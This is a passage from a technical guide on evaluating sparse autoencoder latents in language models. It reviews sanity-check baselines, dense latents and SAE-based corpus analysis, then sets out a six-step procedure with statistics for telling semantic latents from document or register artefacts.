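One can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
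- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that detect each latent stay random, while the thresholds and decoder directions learn.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens and averaged 160 active latents per token.

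| SAE | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The concepts in the third column include sentiment, profession and programming language. Random guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test swaps latent values between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French.

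The paper's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Its headline figures compare the trained SAE with the frozen decoder for concept prediction and with the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing, and no single baseline does that well on both tasks. Across three models or layers and several kinds of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at concept prediction in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

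Still, the gaps are small for SAEs with random parts, and some of the tests may be too imprecise to measure them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audited the measures in SAEBench, which supplied the concept and editing tests. Two other measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The rest were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than expected, so a near tie on one of them is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

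The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the real feature, far above chance in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given feature, which rules out a close match but not a useful partial one. With the limit tightened to 0.95, the similarity to the real feature can be at most 0.31, yet the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which is harder to explain as ordinary feature learning.

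The soft-frozen SAE's label scores averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.5 for chance. But a label describes where a latent fires, which the encoder controls, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. The frozen encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore matters a great deal for labels, although 30% is still a lot for random weights. The BERT study also found readable themes for random directions.

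Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose real features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The rarest features appeared about once in 316,000 samples and the most common about once in 16. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

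Both problems that Heimersheim distinguishes appear here. The SAEs missed most of the rare features. They also had 3,200 latents each, so thousands of latents in the three weaker SAE types either duplicated a recovered feature or matched no real feature closely, though they could still help with reconstruction.

The artificial features fired independently of each other, unlike concepts in real documents, so the percentages don't apply to language models. The bias towards common features probably does apply, and in a collection of 20 documents, one long lease is enough to make "tenants" a common feature.

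### Non-semantic latents that the model uses

A latent that seems to describe formatting or position can still be part of how the model works. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had often suspected that these dense latents were training artifacts, because no obvious concept appears in so much text.

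Many of them follow simple properties of the text. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input. Others fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than on words like "the" and "in". In the last layers, some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter.

None of these latents is semantic, but they aren't document artefacts either, since position and parts of speech exist in every document. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks, the paragraph latents did not respond to them, which suggests that these latents track where a paragraph really begins and not just layout.

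To check whether dense latents come from SAE training, the researchers removed the part of activation space that the dense latents occupied and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the space of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect.

This is good evidence that the signal is in the model's activations. But it doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because a document's offset would pass the same test even if the model didn't use it. If someone removed the lease's offset from the activations, a new SAE would have no offset to learn a latent for. Showing that the model uses the signal requires changing the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

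Sun and colleagues made such changes for two groups of latents. The first group consists of pairs with opposite directions, which often fire on long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. In one passage, one latent of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two fired on healthcare and a press conference.

The researchers let Gemma continue a text normally, then pushed its activations towards each latent of a pair in turn. A second language model judged which latent's activating passages each continuation resembled more. For several pairs in the middle layers, pushing towards a latent reliably moved the continuation towards the topic associated with that latent in the text.

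For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents mark whichever topic is currently active rather than a fixed topic, but they can't rule out that the latents have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

This can mislead anyone who labels latents on a small corpus. If the strongest examples of the casino latent all came from one article, its label would be "casinos". That label would fail on new documents, and the latent would look exactly like a document artefact, even though it had the same function in every document and the model was using it.

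The second group of latents affects the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. These latents lie mostly in directions that have little direct influence on which token comes next, so reading the text that activates them does not help much in interpreting them. Sun and colleagues replaced the activation along one such direction with a constant and measured the change in entropy. For some of these latents, the change was much larger than for randomly chosen latents.

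They also traced part of the mechanism. Before predicting a token, Gemma rescales its activations according to their overall size. A latent can increase that size without favouring any token, which shrinks everything else after the rescaling and makes the prediction less certain. When the researchers held the scaling factor fixed, the effect on entropy became much smaller. This comes close to the evidence Heimersheim wants, because it connects a latent to a computation in the model.

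The evidence for the position and part-of-speech latents is weaker because it shows only that their activity correlates with those properties, not how the model's output changes without these latents. A language model probably uses its position in a sentence, but this evidence doesn't establish that. Sun and colleagues also explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and think some may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features.

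### When describing the text is the aim

Some people use SAEs to study a collection of documents rather than the language model. Heimersheim accepts that latents can be useful for describing activations without matching the model's own features. Jiang and colleagues use SAEs to study documents by running the text through Llama 3.3 70B and recording each latent's highest value in each document. The documents can come from anywhere, including other language models, because Llama is used only to compute activations from the text.

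One of their methods looks for pairs of latents that tend to appear in the same documents. If p(i) is the share of documents where latent i fires and p(i, j) is the share where both fire, their correlation is

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

An NPMI of 0 means that two latents are independent, and 1 means that they always appear together. Suppose two latents each fire in 10% of documents. If they were independent, they would fire together in 1%. If they fire together in 8%, the NPMI is log 8 / −log 0.08, or about 0.82. Jiang and colleagues keep pairs with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels, because latents with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", are expected to appear together.

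In 5,000 documents from the Pile, latents for questions and answers appeared together with latents for software. The documents behind this result were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, one of the Pile's main sources. A register latent for that format is correct, because the format is in the data. The mistake would be to label it "software" and conclude that a collection with more of it must contain more about software.

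The researchers traced another finding through to a model's behaviour. They examined 10,000 prompts and responses from the data used to train Tulu-3, a chat model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) in the prompts were correlated with latents for "hope" in the responses. Someone who thought these latents represented the concept of hope might have concluded that mathematics made the assistant optimistic.

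Reading the examples revealed a more mundane explanation. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct" because the model that wrote them had been instructed to include it as a formatting requirement. Jiang and colleagues then compared prompts whose answers had the sentence with prompts whose answers didn't, and listed five features of the prompts that might trigger it, including having several parts and mentioning a character.

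Finally, they wrote new prompts that varied these features and gave them to Tulu-3. Tulu-3 often used the sentence when a problem had several parts and a character, even in some coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat model with the same base, never did. The latents had described a habit in the training text, and the new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned it. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether Llama 3.3 70B has a feature for the sentence, because the test didn't use an SAE.

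A small corpus is still a problem for this method. If two latents fire only in the same one of N documents, then p(i), p(j) and p(i, j) are all 1/N, and the formula gives log N / log N = 1 whatever N is. In a collection with one lease, latents for "tenants" and "numbered clauses" that fired only there would be perfectly correlated, and because their labels are dissimilar, the filter would keep the pair as an interesting discovery. If 50 latents fired only in that lease, they would produce 1,225 such pairs.

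## How to test a latent for dependence on a document or register

Suppose an SAE trained on 20 documents has a latent labelled "loan default". The examples that activate it most strongly all describe borrowers who have stopped repaying, and most come from one long loan agreement. Six steps can help show whether the latent responds to loan default, the format of contracts or that particular agreement. The latent and its numbers below are invented for illustration.

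### Step 1: Split by document

The test needs whole documents that were held out of SAE training. If a random tenth of the tokens were held out instead, it would almost certainly include tokens from all 20 documents. A latent tied to the loan agreement would then fire on the held-out tokens about as often as on the training tokens, and so would seem to generalise.

The test set may not be independent if it contains an amended version of a loan agreement from the other side of the split. Quoted replies can cause the same problem in 20 Newsgroups. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) grouped exact and near duplicates before splitting prompts, and kept every edited version of a prompt on the same side as the original.

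For another set of prompts, they rejected near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Their cutoff was 0.92, which works for short prompts but would miss many related contracts. If two agreements from one template each contain 1,000 distinct words and share 800 of them, their similarity is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Comparing the agreements passage by passage would find the clauses they share.

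One should also remove boilerplate repeated word for word, such as page headers and disclaimers, but keep the numbering and layout, because later steps test whether the latent depends on them. Documents from the same lender or law firm should stay on the same side of the split.

Choosing latents and setting thresholds also require data that is kept out of the final evaluation. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of paraphrases, used separate source texts for training, measuring how often latents fire, selecting examples and the final evaluation.

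A document-level split stops a latent from passing just because the test set contains pieces of its training documents. But a register latent would still pass, since it fires on contracts that the SAE has never seen. If the loan agreement is the only document in the collection about default, test documents about default will have to come from outside the collection.

### Step 2: Measure how concentrated the firings are

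The next step is to count how many documents the latent's firings effectively come from:

effective number of documents = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's firings that occur in document i. Suppose the latent fires on 400 tokens, 380 of them in the loan agreement and 5 in each of four other documents. The shares are 0.95 for the loan agreement and 0.0125 for each of the other four. Their squares add up to about 0.903, so the effective number of documents is 1/0.903, or about 1.1. If the firings were spread evenly over all 20 documents in the collection, it would be 20.

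Differences in document length can distort the effective number. If the agreement contains half of all the tokens and the other 19 documents share the rest equally, a latent that fires at the same rate everywhere has an effective number of only 3.8. Calculating it from firings per 1,000 tokens instead of raw counts removes this effect.

A low number means that the 400 firings are far from independent. The latent may still track a real topic rather than being an artefact, because real topics also cluster in documents. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) discusses this tendency in words, called burstiness, where some words appear many times in a few documents instead of being scattered across the collection. For example, "default" may appear 300 times in a loan agreement and never in a cookbook.

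It therefore helps to calculate the effective number for "default" and "borrower" as well. If their values are also near 1.1, the latent is no more concentrated than its topic. If they are near 6, the latent fails to activate on most of the documents that mention default, which gives more reason to suspect that it depends on a particular document.

Wang and colleagues use a related measure, persistence lift, to test whether latents follow continuous content. It is the probability that a latent fires in two neighbouring passages of the same document, minus the probability that it fires in two passages of the same lengths from shuffled documents. But a latent for one document would also fire in consecutive passages, so a high lift is ambiguous in the same way as a low effective number.

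Some researchers filter latents by how widely they fire. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, built topic models that describe documents by their SAE latents instead of their words. Before fitting these models, they removed three kinds of latent:

- latents whose descriptions concern programming, mathematics, grammar, text formatting or very common words;
- latents active in more than 1% of the SAE's training data;
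- latents that appear in more than 90% of the documents under study.

The topic models did poorly without this filter, so latents for format and grammar evidently interfere with finding topics. Filtering by description cost only $0.33 in total for eight datasets. But the loan default latent would probably pass all three checks, because it has a topical label, fires rarely and appears in only 5 of 20 documents. The filter removes latents that fire too widely, and it catches a register latent with a misleading label only if that latent is very common. Finding document artefacts requires a check for latents that fire too narrowly, such as a low effective number.

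### Step 3: Cross the topic with the format

The crossed test uses held-out documents in which the topic and the format vary separately. In this example, the topic is loan default, and the format is a contract with numbered clauses and capitalised defined terms. The table shows how many of the 50 documents in each group might activate the latent, depending on what it responds to.

| Held-out documents | Semantic latent | Register latent | Latent for the combination |
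|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts about loan default | 45 | 46 | 45 |
| Other texts about loan default | 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Contracts about something else | 2 | 44 | 3 |
| Other texts about something else | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The semantic latent fires almost as often on news reports and emails about default as on contracts that mention it. The register latent fires on software licences and leases, whatever their subject. The combination latent fires only when both the topic and the format are present, so its label should be something like "default clauses in loan agreements".

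With 50 documents per group, these patterns are hard to confuse. A count of 43 is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 93%, and a count of 3 with about 2% to 16%.

The table doesn't show whether the combination is confined to one source, so the combination latent also needs to be tested on a corpus with many lenders. If the 50 contracts about default come from ten unrelated lenders and the latent fires on agreements from all ten, it isn't specific to the original lender. It may well be specific to that lender if the 45 contracts that activate it all use the original agreement's template and the other five don't.

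A latent that responds only to the original agreement might fire in one or two of the 200 documents. But a sound latent might also fire that rarely if it responds to something narrower than its label, such as clauses that treat default on one loan as default on another. Testing that possibility would require new documents that contain such clauses.

#### Filling the four groups

An exact definition of the format helps. *UNMASK* (2026) describes how a language model can propose surface patterns in a dataset and write each as a true-or-false rule that a computer can run. A rule for contracts might require at least ten numbered clauses. It would apply equally to every document but would miss contracts without numbered clauses.

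Existing collections can supply some of the documents. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) uses a corpus labelled by both genre and topic, in which an album review has the genre "review" and the topic "entertainment". However, the genre labels come from the sources, and the album review comes from a collection of Amazon reviews. A latent that fired on such reviews might be responding to something peculiar to Amazon, so each group in the loan test should include several sources.

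The test also needs passages of equal length and a rule, set in advance, for what counts as firing in a document. A latent that fires by accident on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token passages, but in about 86% of 2,000-token documents. A minimum activation strength also helps. Zheng and colleagues count only activations above the 80th percentile of the latent's nonzero values, which removes most of the weak ones.

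A test in SAEBench, which *Aligned Training* (2026) uses to compare SAEs, resembles Muhamed and colleagues' experiment with professors and nurses. It checks whether removing latents can separate two attributes that occur together in the training data. The result is a score for the whole SAE, so it can't replace the four counts for one latent.

#### When another latent takes over

The SAE may still detect loan default in news reports even if the latent has a low count for them. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates once the SAE has a latent for dates. The SAE in the loan example might likewise have a second latent for default in news reports. "Loan default" would still be too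 broad a label for the original latent, but the two latents together could identify the concept in either format.

The crossed test prevents one from mistaking a response to format for a response to topic. But the groups can still differ in other ways. For example, news reports are usually shorter than contracts and name more people.

### Step 4: Edit documents in pairs

Paired edits reduce these differences. One could change only the format by rewriting a default clause as an email with the same parties, dates and sums, or change only the content by replacing the clause with a confidentiality clause that has the same numbering and capitals. A semantic latent should fire on the email but not on the confidentiality clause, and a register latent should do the reverse.

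The difficulty is that latents often stop firing after harmless edits. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun before and after adding adjectives to it, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". If S₀ is the set of latents active on the plain noun and S₁ is the set active on the noun after the edit, the share lost is

|S₀ \ S₁| / |S₀|

where S₀ \ S₁ means the latents in S₀ that are not in S₁. For instance, if 50 latents are active on "shovel" and adding "yellow" switches off 20 of them, the loss is 40%. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the losses were typically between 20% and 60%, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

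The same SAE could detect about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers when it was applied to activations from earlier layers. A latent's disappearance at one layer therefore doesn't show that the language model failed to represent the concept.

Mei and Ma measured the effect of format more directly by editing 1,000 short prompts and comparing which latents were active at the same word before and after each edit. The table gives averages across 27 public SAEs for eight language models.

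| Edit | Overlap of active latents | Original latents that stopped firing |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a format wrapper, such as "Prompt:" | 0.381 | 47.8% |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | 0.383 | 46.9% |
| Adding punctuation | 0.692 | 18.7% |
| Replacing words with others of the same type | 0.776 | 13.3% |

The overlap is again Jaccard similarity. The format wrapper and an unrelated sentence at the start each switched off almost half of the original latents. So if the loan default latent stops firing when a clause is turned into an email, the new format may not be the cause. One should also add irrelevant text to the clause without changing its format, and check how many of the other latents in the passage each edit switches off.

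Testing several variations of each edit is better than testing one. Mei and Ma looked for latents that changed in the same direction under at least four of five variations of an edit. On new variations, these latents changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool of strongly affected latents.

#### Latents near the TopK cutoff

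In a TopK SAE, a latent can stop firing even if its own value stays the same. Suppose the loan default latent has a value of 3.0 and the lowest value in the top k is 2.9. If an edit strengthens other latents and raises the cutoff to 3.1, the loan default latent stops firing. Bolik and colleagues point out that TopK SAEs can't activate extra latents for new content, because the number of active latents is fixed.

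Huang and colleagues measured how often latents keep firing when a text is paraphrased, using SAEs trained on GPT-2. Rare latents kept firing about 65% of the time in SAEs with k = 32, but only 50% of the time with k = 128. Paraphrasing eliminated 94.1% of the firings closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. For each pair of texts, one should therefore record the latent's value and the cutoff, not just whether the latent fired.

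#### New meanings and new examples

One can also keep the word "default" and change its meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" for the universe and for a gap between teeth. They checked whether the same latent was the most active on the word in both contexts. For the loan example, one could compare "the borrower is in default" with "the default font". If the latent fires equally on both, it responds to the word. Token injection can reveal the same problem, but this test uses natural sentences.

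A language model can also write new examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked for 10 similar ones and counted how many of these activated it. Of 1,347 latents with good labels, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

Most of these failures did not come from flaws in the generated text. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

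A high score on this test wouldn't rule out that the loan default latent depends on a single document or register. If all 15 passages came from one agreement, the new ones would probably copy its style as well as its subject. Passages rewritten by a language model carry a similar risk, because they may share a style of their own.

Paired edits rule out most explanations based on differences between the original documents. But a rewritten passage from the loan agreement may keep the agreement's names and stock phrases, which could preserve a document artefact. The edits should therefore also use passages from held-out documents.

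### Step 5: Retrain without the suspect document

Retraining without the loan agreement tests whether the SAE learned the latent because of that document. One could train five SAEs on all 20 documents, five on all but the agreement, and five on all but another document of similar length. Seeds should differ within each group, and all runs should have the same number of training steps. Feature matching then shows which SAEs contain the latent, as long as the matched latents also fire on the same tokens.

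Suppose the latent appears in all five SAEs trained on the full collection, in none of those trained without the agreement, and in all five trained without the other document. That would be strong evidence that the latent depends on the agreement and doesn't disappear whenever a long document is removed.

Each group needs SAEs trained with different seeds because many latents fail to reappear with a new seed even when the data stay the same, as Paulo and Belrose showed. A latent's absence from a single new SAE would therefore prove little. If removing the agreement made no difference and five of the ten SAEs in the first two groups contained the latent, the chance that they would be exactly the five trained with the agreement is 1 in 252. With three SAEs in each group and the latent in three of the six, the chance is 1 in 20.

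Even if a latent reappears in all five SAEs, its true rate of reappearance is still quite uncertain. With a true rate of 55%, this would happen about 5% of the time. Comparing thousands of latents in one pair of SAEs doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same two training runs. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each independently trained SAE as one observation when they compare groups.

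A latent that disappears with the agreement may still represent a real concept, since the agreement may have been the only document about loan default. To check, one can replace it with an agreement from an unrelated lender and retrain. If the new SAEs learn a latent that fires on default in both agreements, including the one missing from their training data, the concept doesn't depend on the original wording. If they learn a latent that fires only on the replacement, they are probably fitting whichever agreement they are trained on. Neither result rules out a register latent, because both documents are contracts.

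No published study appears to have tested a latent by retraining the SAE with one document removed. With only 20 documents, this should take fairly little compute.

Keeping only the latents that recur across seeds would take even less work, but it wouldn't remove document artefacts. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs and built new SAEs from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. But a latent for the loan agreement could recur in every run and be kept too.

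### Step 6: Intervene on the latent

One test is to change the latent and see whether the language model's output changes as the label predicts. *Ablation* sets the latent to zero, and *steering* adds its direction to the activations. With the prompt "After missing six payments, the borrower was in", ablating a latent labelled "loan default" should make the word "default" less likely. Steering with it should make the model write about missed repayments in news reports as well as in contracts. If steering instead produces numbered clauses about any subject, the latent is more likely to represent the register of contracts.

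Observing where a latent fires can't replace this test. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are always equal in ordinary text, but the output depends on only one of them. The other number also predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that records of activations and outputs usually don't determine what an intervention will do.

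In one example from their paper, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first for the task barely changed that probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it is an illustration rather than a typical case.

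For many latents at once, one can estimate the effect from the model's gradient:

effect ≈ average of Δ · ∇F

Δ is how much the intervention changes each activation, and ∇F is how strongly the output F responds to a small change in each activation. If Δ is (−2, 0) and ∇F is (0.1, 0.5), the estimated effect is their dot product, −0.2.

Across four language models, these gradient estimates had the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, which used the correlation between latent and output, had the right sign for only 17–35%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for latents that never fired there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. The gradient estimates were far off for most latents when Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's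 highest observed activation. For a single suspect latent, running the ablation is safer than estimating its effect.

A clear effect shows that the latent does more than describe the text, but not that it is general, since a document artefact could also affect the output. For example, adding the loan agreement's offset might make the model continue in the style of that agreement. The test should therefore use prompts from several registers and compare the effect with that of other latents active at similar strength. If ablation does nothing, the model may not be using the latent, or other latents may carry the same information.

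### Sample sizes and false alarms

Suppose the loan default latent fires in none of n new documents about loan default. If its true rate is r, the probability of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives an upper limit on r with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 5% with 60 documents, 14% with 20 and 45% with 5, so five failures out of five are compatible with a latent that works almost half the time. The documents must also be independent, so 60 passages from three loan agreements count as closer to three documents than to 60.

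*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested whether language models represent an emotion similarly across topics, such as grief over a death and grief over a lost career. None of its 48 tests, which used four short texts per topic, was significant after correction for multiple testing. But the paper estimates that the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting most of the differences it observed, and that an adequate test would need about three times as many texts. With so small a sample, the results don't settle whether the representation of an emotion depends on the topic.

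Testing many latents produces false alarms by chance. If an SAE has 4,000 latents and none depends on format, testing each at the 5% level will still produce about 200 false alarms. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each latent needs a p-value of at most 0.0000125. With five documents in each of two groups, even a latent that fires in every document in one group and none in the other has a p-value of 0.008, which is far too high. With ten documents in each group, such a latent would just pass.

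The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the latents that one flags. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

pᵢ ≤ i · q / m

and flags the i latents with the smallest p-values. With 4,000 latents and a target q of 10%, for example, it can flag 300 latents if the 300th p-value is at most 0.0075. About 30 of them might be false alarms.

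Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate differently, by comparing latents with synthetic copies called knockoffs. A knockoff imitates a latent's correlations with other latents but adds no information about the outcome. Out of 512 latents from Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar selected 129 as relevant to sentiment at a target rate of 10%, so about 13 might be false discoveries. The method protects against coincidence but not against confusing content with format. If positive reviews in the dataset tend to contain bullet points, a latent for bullet points does predict sentiment, so selecting it doesn't count as a false discovery.

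If a language model sorts the documents by whether they contain the topic, its inconsistency adds further noise. Chanin isolated this kind of noise in label scores by evaluating the same 1,000 latents repeatedly, so that the choice of latents couldn't cause the variation. For the crossed test, one could run the language model on the same 200 documents several times and count how many change groups.

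The concentration measure can also reduce the number of tests. If 100 of the 4,000 latents have an effective number of documents below 2, testing only those 100 at the 5% level would produce at most about five false alarms on average. This works only if the concentration figures come from the training documents and the tests use held-out ones. Otherwise the same chance pattern could both cause a latent to be chosen for testing and produce a false alarm in the test.
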